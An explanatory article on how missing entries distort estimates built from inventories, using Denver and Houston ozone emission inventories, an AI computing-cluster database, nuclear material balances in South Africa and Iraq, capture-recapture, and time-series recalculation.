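# Forecasts and capability estimates built on incomplete input inventories

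## What an input inventory is and which conclusions rest on it

An input inventory is a list of the sources or resources that go into an estimate, with an amount for each. Air regulators keep inventories of pollution sources, electricity planners keep them for large loads, and AI researchers have begun to build them for chips and data centres. People usually add up the amounts, compare the total with an earlier year's, project it forward and draw conclusions. If something is missing from the inventory, some of those conclusions no longer hold and others do, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

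The area around Denver, Colorado, has too much ground-level ozone, a lung irritant that forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (carbon-based vapours from fuels, solvents and plants) react in sunlight. The state therefore has to list everything there that emits either pollutant. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Plan Approval; Colorado; 2017 Base Year Inventory and Emission Statement Rule* (2024) puts emissions from human activity on a typical July day in 2017 at 202.9 tons of nitrogen oxides and 405.7 tons of volatile organic compounds. Oil and gas operations account for 78.2 tons of the nitrogen oxides and 211.1 tons of the organic compounds.

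In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed about 500 AI computing clusters, which are large groups of AI chips on one site. They worked from company announcements, news articles and existing lists of supercomputers, and they estimate that their list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. (Epoch AI, the research group that hosts the database, has since marked it as deprecated and directs readers to a newer one on data centres.) Unlike Colorado, which has a legal duty to list everything and may miss something without knowing it, Pilz and colleagues knew that most of the capacity was missing and had to argue that the clusters they had listed were enough for their purposes.

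### The terms in one table

The county below is invented so that the true amounts can be shown next to the recorded ones. Amounts are in tons of nitrogen oxides per day.

| Category | Activity per day, base year | Per-unit factor | Recorded, base year | True, base year | Projected, five years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | 20 million miles | 1.5 tons per million miles | 30 | 30 | 20 |
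| Power plants | 40 gigawatt-hours | 0.5 tons per gigawatt-hour | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Drilling engines | 5 wells | 2 tons per well | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Construction machinery | not listed | none | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 60 | 80 | 45 |

The first three rows make up the county's inventory. Each is a **category**, a group of entries that the compiler estimates by one method. Compilers use categories because nobody can measure every source. Colorado can ask a power plant for its emissions, but it can't measure the emissions from every can of paint, so it estimates sources such as coatings, pesticides and household products in bulk.

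The **per-unit factor** is the amount assigned to one unit of activity, here 2 tons for each well drilled. Air-quality planners call it an emission factor. The general formula in EPA's *Emissions Inventory Guidance for Implementation of Ozone and Particulate Matter* (2017) is

E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

where E is emissions, A is activity, EF is the emission factor and ER is the percentage that pollution controls and rules remove. The invented county has no controls, so its drilling engines come to 5 × 2 = 10 tons. If its power plants installed equipment that removed 80%, their 20 tons would fall to 4. A published factor is typically an average over facilities that somebody has measured. According to EPA's *Managing Air Quality*, differences in raw materials, operating conditions and controls can change a given facility's emissions significantly.

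AI inventories use the same kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates a cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 1.82 for other server equipment, then by a ratio for the building's own consumption (1.14 on average for specialised AI facilities in 2023). By that formula, 100,000 chips rated at 700 watts each need about 145 megawatts. If the 1.82 is a tenth too low, the estimate is also a tenth too low for every cluster whose owner hasn't published a power figure.

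The **baseline** is the inventory total for the reference year, 60 tons, and the **projection** is the estimated total for a future year, 45 tons. **Coverage** is the recorded amount divided by the true amount, here 60/80, or 75%. It varies by source, from 100% for vehicles and power plants to 50% for drilling and zero for construction machinery. Real compilers don't know the true amounts, so they have to estimate coverage using information from outside the inventory. Pilz and colleagues did this by comparing the total performance in their database with public estimates of AI chip production and sales.

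### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory can leave out a whole category. Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the greenhouse-gas guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), attribute this to processes that nobody has recognised yet and to emissions that nobody knows how to measure. Gaps in a default method can also cause omissions. The default method for locomotives in EPA's 2017 guidance had no estimate for Amtrak or commuter trains, so a state that used only the default figures would have recorded those trains at zero. Some omissions are deliberate. Epoch AI's database leaves out clusters far smaller than the largest of their day; for most of the period it covers, the cut-off is 1% of the leading cluster's performance. This rule is sensible for studying leading systems and causes an error only when somebody reads the sum of the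 rows as a world total.

An inventory can also include a category but understate its amount, because either the activity count or the per-unit factor is too low. In the invented county, the count of five wells is correct, but each well emits 4 tons, more than the inventory's per-unit factor. This error is harder to spot than a missing row because the number looks like any other. CPR News (2022) reported that Colorado regulators withdrew large parts of a draft ozone plan in 2022 because they had put nitrogen oxides from preparing new wells at 17 tons instead of 33.

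An emission factor can be too low because the measurements behind it are unrepresentative. Frey and colleagues give the example of a plant with data from full-load operation but none from start-up, and EPA notes that emission rates during start-up and shutdown can be much higher than normal. Compilers sometimes correct for optimism. For tanks that hold oil and condensate at well sites, Colorado reduces the rated efficiency of the control equipment twice, once for faults and real operating conditions and once for operators who don't follow the rules.

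Double counting makes the total too high. In an air inventory, this can happen when regulators record a source individually as a large facility and also include it in their bulk estimate of small sources. In *Emissions Inventory Guidance*, a set of EPA training slides, Houyoux (2023) tells states to check for this overlap. In the AI database, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one when an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20% or replaces most of its chips. Anyone who adds up all the rows without following the links counts some hardware twice.

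A double count can also cancel an omission. If the invented county had counted its power plants twice, its total would have been exactly right at 80 tons, even though three rows would have been wrong.

Inventories can also rely on outdated data. Colorado estimated its 2017 figures for small scattered sources by interpolating linearly between EPA's inventories for 2016 and 2023. That is probably harmless for paint and pesticides, but outdated data matters more for AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. At that rate, the largest system's performance would have grown about fivefold between March 2025, the date of Epoch AI's coverage estimate, and December 2026.

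### Why error bars do not cover an absent entry

Compilers usually attach a range to each entry. The IPCC convention is a 95% confidence interval, which a method should produce in such a way that it encloses the true value 95 times in 100. Suppose the invented county puts ±10% on each category it lists: 3 tons for vehicles, 2 for power plants and 1 for drilling. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

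√(3² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 3.7

So the county reports 60 ± 3.7 tons, or roughly 56 to 64. The true amount is 80.

Construction machinery adds nothing to the range because its recorded amount is zero, and ten per cent of zero is zero. Similarly, the ±1 ton for drilling covers scatter around the factor of 2 tons per well, but not the possibility that the factor itself is wrong.

Statisticians call the scatter random error and the displacement bias. More measurements shrink random error but don't reduce a bias that comes from omitting construction machinery. Frey and colleagues place omissions and double counting among the uncertainties that statistical methods may not address, and they point out that an inventory can be precise but inaccurate. Better data on the listed categories can even mislead readers. If the county measured its vehicles perfectly, its range would narrow to 60 ± 2.2 tons, and readers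 would have more confidence in a figure that is still 20 tons short.

Reported uncertainty may rise when a more detailed method picks up emissions that a simpler one had missed. Frey and colleagues argue that this often happens because the earlier range was too narrow, not because knowledge has been lost.

An analyst can widen the range to allow for a missing source only with some idea of what is missing. Somebody who suspects that construction machinery was left out can ask an expert for a plausible amount, say 5 to 20 tons, and include it, but construction machinery is then an entry on the list. There is no number to put in for a source that nobody suspects. This is presumably why the flowchart in *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), the IPCC's update of the chapter, has compilers check whether they have assessed bias, and removed it as far as they can judge, before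 they combine any ranges.

### Level, growth rate, share and verdict

People draw four kinds of conclusion from an inventory. A **level** is an amount at one time, such as the county's 60 tons. A **growth rate** is the change over a period, such as the 25% fall the county projects over five years. A **share** is one part divided by the whole. By the county's figures, road vehicles make up half. A **verdict** is a judgment about whether the total stays within a limit. If the county's limit were 50 tons, its projected total of 45 tons would pass.

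A share needs particular care because it depends on what the total includes. Oil and gas operations produce 52% of the human-made organic compounds in the Denver inventory. Colorado lists natural emissions separately, at another 419 tons a day. Including them in the total would lower the oil and gas share to about 26% without changing any entry.

The same omission can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. Pilz and colleagues' database has coverage of only 10–20%, so adding up its entries does not give the world's total computing capacity. They still report that the United States holds about 75% of the performance in the database, and that industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, because they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative despite uneven reporting. That belief is a judgement about the clusters the database is missing. Their growth rate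 of 2.5 times per year comes from a regression on 57 systems that each ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they entered service, so it would not change even if hundreds of small clusters were missing.

### How a US state air plan works

In a state air plan, all four kinds of conclusion depend on one set of inventories, and the conclusions have legal consequences. EPA sets a limit on the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air, which for ozone is 0.070 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Where the air exceeds the limit, EPA designates a nonattainment area and classifies it as Marginal, Moderate, Serious, Severe or Extreme. The state must then submit an implementation plan, and higher classifications carry more requirements.

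The plan starts from a **base-year inventory**. The U.S. Code requires a "comprehensive, accurate, current inventory of actual emissions from all sources" of the relevant pollutants in the area. "Actual" means emissions under real operation, not the maximum that a permit allows. EPA's guidance counts even wildfires and natural seeps of oil and gas among the sources. But Houyoux advises states to concentrate on the largest contributors, on sources likely to grow, and on entries with outdated methods or inaccurate data.

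An inventory depends on the boundary of the area as much as on the list of sources. EPA at first left part of Weld County out of the Denver area for the current ozone limit. After a 2020 court decision, it added the rest of the county, and Colorado had to submit a new inventory.

The state then prepares a **projected inventory** for the year in which the area should meet the limit, adjusting its base-year figures for growth, closures and new controls. The federal rule for fine-particle pollution, eCFR's *Emissions inventory requirements*, defines this projection as the future emissions of the sources in the base-year inventory, plus any new sources. A source that was operating in the base year but missing from that inventory fits neither category, so it can easily be left out of the projection too.

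The **attainment demonstration** converts tons of emissions into ozone concentrations. Ozone forms in the air, so the state can't simply scale its concentration with emissions. For areas that EPA classifies as Serious or worse, the Clean Air Act requires a computer model of the chemistry. Modellers run it with base-year emissions and again with projected emissions, including the plan's new controls, and compare the results with the limit. They use a separate modelling inventory, which is hourly and gridded and usually covers a much larger region than the nonattainment area. EPA encourages states to keep the planning and modelling inventories consistent but accepts differences, so an error in one may not be in the other. The state must also show reasonable further progress, meaning yearly cuts from the baseline large enough to meet the limit on time.

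Before submitting the plan, the state gives public notice and offers a hearing. EPA then publishes a proposed decision, takes comments and issues a final decision. This process can take years. Colorado first submitted its 2017 inventory in July 2020 and submitted a revised version in June 2023. EPA proposed to approve the revised version in April 2024, almost seven years after the July day it describes.

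In that notice, EPA evaluated the inventory category by category, mostly on method. It found the estimate of natural emissions adequate, for instance, because Colorado used the model that EPA guidance recommends. For the whole inventory, it found that the state had used the most current and accurate information available to it at the time. An estimate for a category can be too low and still pass that test, as long as the state followed an accepted method and nobody had offered better data.

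## Finding a missing category and estimating its size

An inventory can pass EPA's review because its compilers followed accepted methods, even if nobody has compared the result with anything outside it. Finding a gap takes an **independent check**, a comparison with evidence that the compilers didn't use. The procedures below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, which is a sensible order to try them in because an afternoon with a checklist may make a research flight unnecessary.

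### Checklists and records kept for other purposes

A completeness checklist names every category that a given kind of inventory might contain. Compilers can borrow one from a larger area or an earlier year. For each category, they enter either an amount or a reason for having none, because a zero can mean that the source doesn't exist there, that nobody has estimated it, or that another category already includes it. The recorded amount for construction machinery in the invented county was zero. If the entry had been "not estimated", readers would have known that something was missing, though not how much.

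A checklist can include only sources that someone has already identified. *Emissions Modeling of Specific Highly Reactive Volatile Organic Compounds*, by Thomas, Smith and colleagues, describes two sources around Houston, Texas, that had gone unreported. At large tank farms, operators were letting the tanks' floating roofs come to rest on their support legs, and the liquid left in the bottom filled the space below the roof with vapour, which then escaped. This added more than 7,000 tons of organic compounds a year. Gas escaping from storage tanks at oil and gas wells added an estimated 80,000 tons, because there were so many small sites. Remote sensing first revealed the tank-roof losses, and compilers anywhere can now add both sources to their checklists.

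Records kept for another purpose can also supply an amount. If building permits in the invented county show 40 active sites, and similar sites elsewhere each emit 0.25 tons a day, the missing row is about 10 tons a day. A drilling permit revealed Colorado's error this way, and chip production figures help check lists of AI clusters. Where no such record exists, a regulator can sometimes arrange for one. For example, the US Coast Guard agreed to keep records of barge activity around Houston, where leaking barges were another suspected source.

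These comparisons can also mislead. A company may hold a permit for a well it never drilled. If it fills in the permit and the emissions return from the same spreadsheet, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

### Measuring the air over Houston

Houston has a huge refining and petrochemical industry and a long-standing ozone problem. In December 2000, Texas adopted a plan that required industry there to cut its nitrogen oxide emissions by 90%. A group of companies challenged the plan, arguing that going from 80% to 90% wasn't worth the cost and that the plan would fail anyway because it ignored the organic compounds that plants release when something goes wrong. In a June 2001 settlement, the state agreed to investigate whether cuts in the most reactive organic compounds could replace the last ten percentage points of the nitrogen oxide cut.

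In August and September 2000, more than 200 scientists from over 40 organisations studied the air around Houston, partly from aircraft. They found far more ethylene and propylene than the emissions in the inventory could have produced. Both are light olefins, small hydrocarbon molecules that form ozone very quickly. Thomas and colleagues, who worked for the state's environmental agency, write that companies had under-reported emissions of both by as much as tenfold or more.

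Going from "far too low" to a number in tons was harder. An aircraft measures concentrations, which depend on the wind and on how quickly the air mixes, whereas an inventory lists tons per day. A ratio gets round this. Olefins and nitrogen oxides from the same plant spread out in the same air, so both thin out at about the same rate. Close to the plant, before much of the olefin has reacted, their ratio in the plume is therefore about the same as their ratio at the source. The estimate is then

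missing olefins = (measured ratio × reported nitrogen oxides) − reported olefins

This works only if the reported nitrogen oxide emissions are about right, and there were good reasons to think they were. *Emission measurements of alkenes, alkanes, SO2, and NO2 from stationary sources* (Johansson, Mellqvist and colleagues, 2014) explains that nitrogen oxides come mostly from burning fuel in a limited number of places and leave through flues that a company can monitor. Organic vapours, by contrast, can leak from tens of thousands of points.

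In October 2001, a Baylor University aircraft flew through four plumes in which the ratio of light olefins to nitrogen oxides and their reaction products was between 0.8 and 1. Texas treated this as roughly one to one and raised the olefin estimate for each large olefin-emitting plant until it matched the plant's reported nitrogen oxides, molecule for molecule. Because the molecules differ in weight, a plant with 10 tons of nitrogen oxides, counted as nitrogen dioxide, would get about 6 tons of ethylene or 9 of propylene. The version of the adjustment that stayed constant over time added 155 tons a day across eight counties, where industrial sources had reported 149 tons a day of organic compounds of all kinds.

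Four plumes are thin evidence for such a large correction. EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of Air Quality Implementation Plans* (2005) accepted it given the information available, but acknowledged that an across-the-board adjustment was "not the preferable way to estimate emissions". The aircraft data couldn't show which equipment was leaking. This rule would add too much olefin for a plant with big boilers and tight valves and too little for a leaky plant with small boilers.

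The best evidence for the adjustment came from the state's ozone model. Stoeckenius, Yarwood and Lau, in *Evaluation of the Houston Ozone Modeling Emissions Inventory via Inverse Modeling*, ran it with the reported and the adjusted inventories and compared the results with ground monitors. They also calculated how strongly the model's output responded to each group of sources, and looked for the changes in emissions that would best remove its remaining errors against the aircraft data:

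observed − predicted = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

Here each S is the response to one group and each β is the fractional change in that group's emissions. These are some of the daily ozone peaks, in parts per billion:

| Day in August 2000 | Monitors | Model, reported inventory | Model, adjusted inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 194 | 118 | 198 |
| 27 | 87 | 108 | 124 |
| 29 | 146 | 118 | 156 |
| 30 | 201 | 149 | 151 |

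The adjustment made a big difference on the 25th and hardly any on the 30th. On the 27th, a day with little ozone, it made the model worse. Over the high-ozone days, though, Stoeckenius and colleagues found a major improvement, and their fit gave no support for a further uniform increase in industrial organic compounds. This finding was not wholly independent, because Yarwood had proposed the one-to-one ratio. Ground-level and tall industrial sources affected the results in such similar ways that the calculation couldn't divide the error between them. The team also couldn't distinguish too little organic vapour from too much nitrogen oxide using ozone readings alone, so they had to include measurements of nitrogen compounds.

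With the larger inventory, Texas found that an 80% cut in industrial nitrogen oxides plus a 36% cut in the four most important reactive compounds would lower ozone as much as the 90% cut. It changed its rules accordingly. Plants had to keep their releases of these compounds below 1,200 pounds an hour, and those in Harris County, which contains most of the city, also had an annual cap. The hourly limit addressed the companies' point about malfunctions. A modelling study had found that a sudden release of 10,000 pounds at the worst time and place could add 10–20 parts per billion of ozone.

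Even after the 36% cut, the modelled emissions of these compounds were higher than the amount companies had originally reported for 2000. Anyone working from the reported inventory would have seen little to gain from controlling the emissions.

Texas left the other organic compounds as reported, although they escape from the same kinds of equipment. One state study suggested that the inventory understated them by a factor of 4.8. When modellers applied that factor, predicted peak ozone rose by 2 to 29 parts per billion, depending on the day, but the model's fit got slightly worse. EPA accepted the unadjusted figures because nobody could say what the right adjustment was. That's understandable, but using the unadjusted figures amounts to estimating the correction at zero, and the evidence at the time pointed to something higher.

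Later measurements suggest that the gap was large. Johansson and colleagues drove an optical instrument around industrial sites in 2006, 2009, 2011 and 2012. They calculated the flow of gas in kilograms per hour from the wind speed and the total amount of gas in the air above the vehicle. In 2006 they found 12,276 kilograms per hour of alkanes (a less reactive family of hydrocarbons) coming from the Houston Ship Channel, compared with 1,208 in the inventory. In 2011 they found 11,569, compared with 894 in the inventory.

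Scientists flew over Houston again in 2006. According to *Texas petrochemical emissions down, but still underestimated, says study* (University of Colorado at Boulder, 2010), concentrations of ethylene and propylene had fallen by 52% and 48% since 2000, but the industry's inventories were no more accurate than before. Rebecca Washenfelder, who led the study, pointed out that plants had tens of thousands of valves and fittings, and that the leak rates of most were assumed rather than measured.

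Organic emissions were typically 5 to 15 times the reported amount, far more than unusual conditions during a few weeks of measurement could explain. Johansson and colleagues found that two apparent malfunctions at one petrochemical complex raised average emissions by about 20%. Weather during the campaigns could typically have raised emissions from storage tanks by up to 35–45% above the annual average. The method also didn't overestimate emissions across the board, since sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide typically measured between half and twice the reported amounts.

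In *A Comparison of Ambient and Emissions VOC to NOx Ratios*, Jolly, Mercado and Sullivan used a cheaper version of the ratio check that needs no aircraft. They took readings from two existing ground monitors, sorted them by wind direction and compared each ratio with the inventory for the sources upwind. For most compounds and directions, the under-reporting ranged from almost nothing to about ninefold. Aircraft measurements had found 20- to 70-fold under-reporting at isolated plants in a neighbouring county. Jolly and colleagues had little confidence in their exact figures, partly because winds curve. At one monitor, the highest butadiene readings came when the wind blew from 10 to 20 degrees to one side of the only large source. This kind of check can therefore show that an industrial inventory is too low, but can't be used to work out the correct figure.

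### Material balances

A material balance compares what goes into a plant with what comes out, and it works when the possible gap is large compared with the measurement error. Nuclear plants rely on it because their operators weigh and analyse the material closely. A refinery can't find its leaks this way. Johansson and colleagues note that reported emissions are typically only 0.01–0.02% of what a plant handles, so even ten times as much would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

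DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy (DOE), gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the closing stock. The part in brackets is what should be there according to the records. MUF, "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that and the measured closing stock. People have to measure the closing stock because if they calculate it from the other three numbers, MUF is always zero, even if material is missing.

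Suppose a plant opens with 100 kg, receives 50, ships 44 and closes with 103. The books give 106 kg, so MUF is 3 kg. If the standard errors of the four measurements are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of MUF is

√(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.1 kg

The 3 kg gap is 2.7 standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than once in 100 periods, so it is worth investigating. If the standard error were 2 kg, a 3 kg gap would be unremarkable.

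The test can reliably detect only losses above a certain size. If the plant investigates whenever MUF exceeds 1.65 standard errors (1.8 kg), it will have a false alarm in about one period in 20. A real loss of 1.8 kg will trigger an investigation only half the time. For a 95% chance of triggering one, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 3.6 kg. For sealed items that staff can count, there is no measurement error, so any gap means something is wrong.

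### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material worldwide, a list of everything it held. The country had been enriching uranium since the 1970s, and people had long suspected it of building weapons, so the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

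The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that the country's Atomic Energy Corporation first offered the IAEA team the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. The team said these weren't enough and obtained the accounts, the history of imports and the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The safeguards rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

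The balance used uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one without creating or destroying uranium-235, so the amounts in the two streams should add up to the amount in the feed. If the feed contained noticeably more than the two declared streams, South Africa might have been hiding enriched uranium.

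The team found an apparent discrepancy, probably because managers had seen little financial value in the depleted uranium and had never set up a formal programme to control how well they measured it. In a hypothetical example, a plant separates 100 tons of natural uranium, which is 0.71% uranium-235, into product enriched to 90% and depleted uranium at 0.45%. The product contains about 261 kg of uranium-235. If the depleted uranium is actually at 0.43%, the product contains another 20 kg that nobody has declared. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the depleted uranium can therefore hide about 8% of the product, or make it seem that about 8% is missing.

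Over the following year the team went back four times and examined thousands of operating records. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that this work substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that the balance was now consistent with the feed. The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its operating history, shutdowns and chemical losses. The estimate was consistent with the declared amount, and it was a valuable check because it didn't start from the declared product.

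In March 1993, between the two reports, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons, with six devices completed and a seventh begun. The 1992 report did not mention them. Inspectors had visited the desert site where South Africa completed two test shafts in the 1970s, and had found no evidence of testing. The list of highly enriched uranium was still complete, because workers had melted down the weapons' cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. A material balance can confirm an amount without showing how the material was used.

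Some gaps remained in 1993. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because the staff considered it ordinary metal. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA did not reach its broadest conclusion for South Africa, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, until its statement for 2010.

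### Iraq's missing paperwork

In South Africa, inspectors could measure the enriched uranium because it still existed, but Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence. After losing the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and give them up under UN inspection. That year it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records of the destruction. For more than a decade, it couldn't prove that it had destroyed everything it had made, and several governments took the unaccounted-for weapons as evidence of a hidden arsenal. After the 2003 invasion, a US-led search found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile.

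Suppose a country's records show 100 shells made and 70 destroyed, and inspectors find none, leaving 30 unaccounted for. The country may have hidden them or destroyed them without recording it, or the production figure may be 30 too high. More precise measurement wouldn't help, because it can't reveal a removal that nobody recorded. The gap is evidence of a hidden stock only if a hidden stock is more likely than the alternatives to produce such a gap. If somebody thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden stock, and the gap is equally likely with or without one, the chance is still 20% after the gap is found.

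Physical inspection can answer questions that paperwork leaves open. Kelley, a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The earlier programme had been destroyed in the early 1990s. His first lesson for future inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. The equivalent for an equipment inventory is to record retirements as carefully as purchases, because otherwise scrapped machines look the same as hidden ones.

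### Comparing overlapping lists

When two people have separately listed the same kind of thing, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The name for this is capture-recapture, and the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of items on both and N is the estimated total.

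Suppose one researcher has listed 300 computing clusters and another has listed 200, with 60 in common. The first researcher found 60 of the second one's 200, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all clusters, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. Together they have listed 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different clusters, or 44% of that total. Because of chance alone, the usual 95% range for the total is roughly 800 to 1,200. Matching errors can also change the estimate. If ten of the shared clusters go unnoticed because they have different names on the two lists, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 1,200.

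The bigger problem is the assumption that being on one list makes a cluster no more likely to be on the other. Famous clusters get onto everybody's list. Suppose that there really are 1,000 clusters, 200 famous and 800 obscure:

| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| On list B | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| On both | 126 | 9 | 135 |
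| Estimate, n₁ × n₂ / m | 200 | 800 | 444 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 135 clusters, so the formula gives a total of 444 when there are 1,000. Together the lists contain 365 different clusters, so the researchers would think they had covered 82% of the total when they had covered 36.5%. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but only because every cluster in the example is in the right group and the lists are independent within each group. Lists can also overlap less than independent lists would, for instance if one draws on permits for new buildings and the other on conversions of old ones. The estimate is then too high.

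The formula estimates the number of clusters, but most people want to know about computing capacity. If each famous cluster has 50,000 chips and each obscure one has 2,000, the 365 listed clusters contain about 87% of all the chips but make up only 36.5% of the clusters. The listed share of chips could easily be smaller than the listed share of clusters if the largest owners are the most secretive. Multiplying a capacity total by a coverage figure that comes from counting items is therefore a mistake.

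### What each method misses, and omissions made on purpose

| Method | What it misses | How somebody could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Categories that nobody has thought of | Fill in the row with a small amount |
| Records kept for another purpose | Activity that leaves no such record | Work without the permit |
| Outside measurements | Sources that are idle, or downwind of the instruments, at the time | Cut back while the instruments are there |
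| Material balance | Gaps smaller than the measurement error | Leave out both a delivery and what it produced |
| Overlapping lists | Anything with no chance of being on either list | Stay out of all the sources that list-makers use |

A check for omissions is less useful if the supplier of the records knows about it in advance, because a deliberate omission may change once somebody starts looking for it, while an accidental one won't. Suppliers often have a motive to underreport. Low figures saved the tank operators around Houston money until Texas counted their losses and they had to pay significant back fees. That doesn't show that they hid anything, because an honest company that uses a standard leak rate can report the same wrong number as a dishonest one. Measuring the air can't show whether the error was deliberate.

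Records from a single source may agree with one another and still leave something out. In South Africa, the Atomic Energy Corporation wouldn't name the foreign suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, and the IAEA team never saw the shipping documents. The suppliers' export records would have been a proper check on the imports. The team did have some evidence that didn't depend on what the corporation told it. It analysed uranium samples for signs that imported enriched uranium had gone through the enrichment plants, and it asked to visit places not on South Africa's list.

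An upper limit based on capacity is also hard to evade, because a plant is harder to hide than its output. But it applies only to plants that inspectors know about, and some omissions are information rather than material. Western intelligence agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the Pakistani network that supplied its nuclear programme, but according to Kelley, they were surprised to learn in 2003 that Libya had also received drawings and instructions for building a bomb.

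## Recalculating the baseline and the projection

Once compilers have estimated the size of a missing category, they have to decide which years to add it to. The current year is the obvious choice, because the evidence usually comes from that year. But if they add it only there, anyone who compares the new total with an older one will see an increase caused only by the correction.

In the invented county, the recorded baseline was 60 tons of nitrogen oxides a day and the true amount was 80. Suppose that five years later vehicles have fallen to 20 tons and power plants to 15, while drilling is still at 20 and construction at 10. The corrected inventory for that year totals 65 tons, which is 8% above the old baseline but 19% below the corrected one.

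**Recalculation** means re-estimating past years so that the corrected method or added category applies to the whole series. Under the IPCC's guidance chapter, *Time Series Consistency* (Witi, Romano and colleagues, 2019), a country that adds a category has to calculate it for every year since the emissions began. If a factory opened in 2015, its emissions in 2010 were zero, so the later rise is a real increase in emissions.

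Per-unit factors need the same care. If better measurements show that drilling engines have always emitted 4 tons per well, the new factor should be used for every year. If operators switched to larger engines three years ago, the old factor is still right for earlier years, and using the new one throughout would hide a real increase. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because people often start measuring when they change something. Witi and colleagues give the example of an aluminium plant whose manager collects detailed data while working to reduce emissions. The resulting factor applies to the improved plant and might be wrong for earlier years.

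### Filling in years that nobody measured

The data for a new method often don't exist for earlier years. Compilers then have to join estimates from different methods into one series, which the IPCC calls splicing.

The **overlap** technique uses years for which both methods give a result. Suppose the old method gives 100, 105 and 110 for the last three years, and the new method gives 120, 126 and 132. For some earlier year there is only an old estimate, 80. The new figure is 1.2 times the old one in all three overlap years, so the recalculated value is 80 × 1.2 = 96. The general formula is

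y₀ = x₀ × (1/k) × Σ (yᵢ / xᵢ)

where x₀ is the old estimate for the year to be filled in, y₀ is its recalculated value, xᵢ and yᵢ are the old and new estimates for each overlap year, and k is the number of overlap years.

Without the splice, the series would rise 50%, from 80 to 120. The splice raises the starting figure to 96, which reduces the rise to 25%. The old series also grew 25%, from 80 to 100. The splice always preserves the old growth rate because it assumes that the old method had the trend right and only the level wrong.

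When the two methods differ by a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, the compiler adds the average difference. Here the differences are 20, 21 and 22, which would give 80 + 21 = 101 for the earlier year. Since the ratio is constant while the difference grows, 96 is the better estimate.

Overlap fails when the relationship between the methods is changing. Ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 also average 1.2, which raises the old estimate of 80 to 96. But if the ratio has been rising by 0.1 a year, it was probably about 1.0 in the year before the overlap, and if the 80 is for that year, it needs no correction. One year of overlap can't show a trend, so Witi and colleagues prefer several.

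Their worked example, for methane from charcoal production in an imaginary country, has seven overlap years with ratios between 0.90 and 0.96. The average is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.028, which they consider low enough. They therefore multiply the old 2001 estimate of 4,000 by 0.93 to get 3,720. The ratio was 0.96 in the two overlap years closest to the gap, though, and using that would give 3,840. The 3% difference hardly matters here, but it shows how the choice of overlap years can affect the estimate.

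Overlap has a further problem when a category was missing altogether, because there is no old estimate to multiply by the ratio. A compiler can apply the ratio to the inventory's total instead, but that assumes the missing source grew in step with everything else, which is hard to justify for a source that nobody was tracking.

**Surrogate data** usually work better for a missing category. The compiler picks a statistic that rises and falls with the emissions and scales by it:

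y₀ = yₜ × (s₀ / sₜ)

Here yₜ is the estimate for a year with good data, and s₀ and sₜ are the values of the statistic in the two years. The invented county has 40 active building sites and 10 tons a day from construction machinery. If permits show that it had 30 sites in an earlier year, the estimate for that year is 10 × 30/40 = 7.5 tons. Fuel sales, the number of vehicles on the road and milk production can be used the same way in other cases. Witi and colleagues advise testing several statistics and not relying on any of them for long periods. Emissions can change when the statistic doesn't. For example, if builders replaced old diggers with cleaner ones, emissions per site would fall but the permits would look the same.

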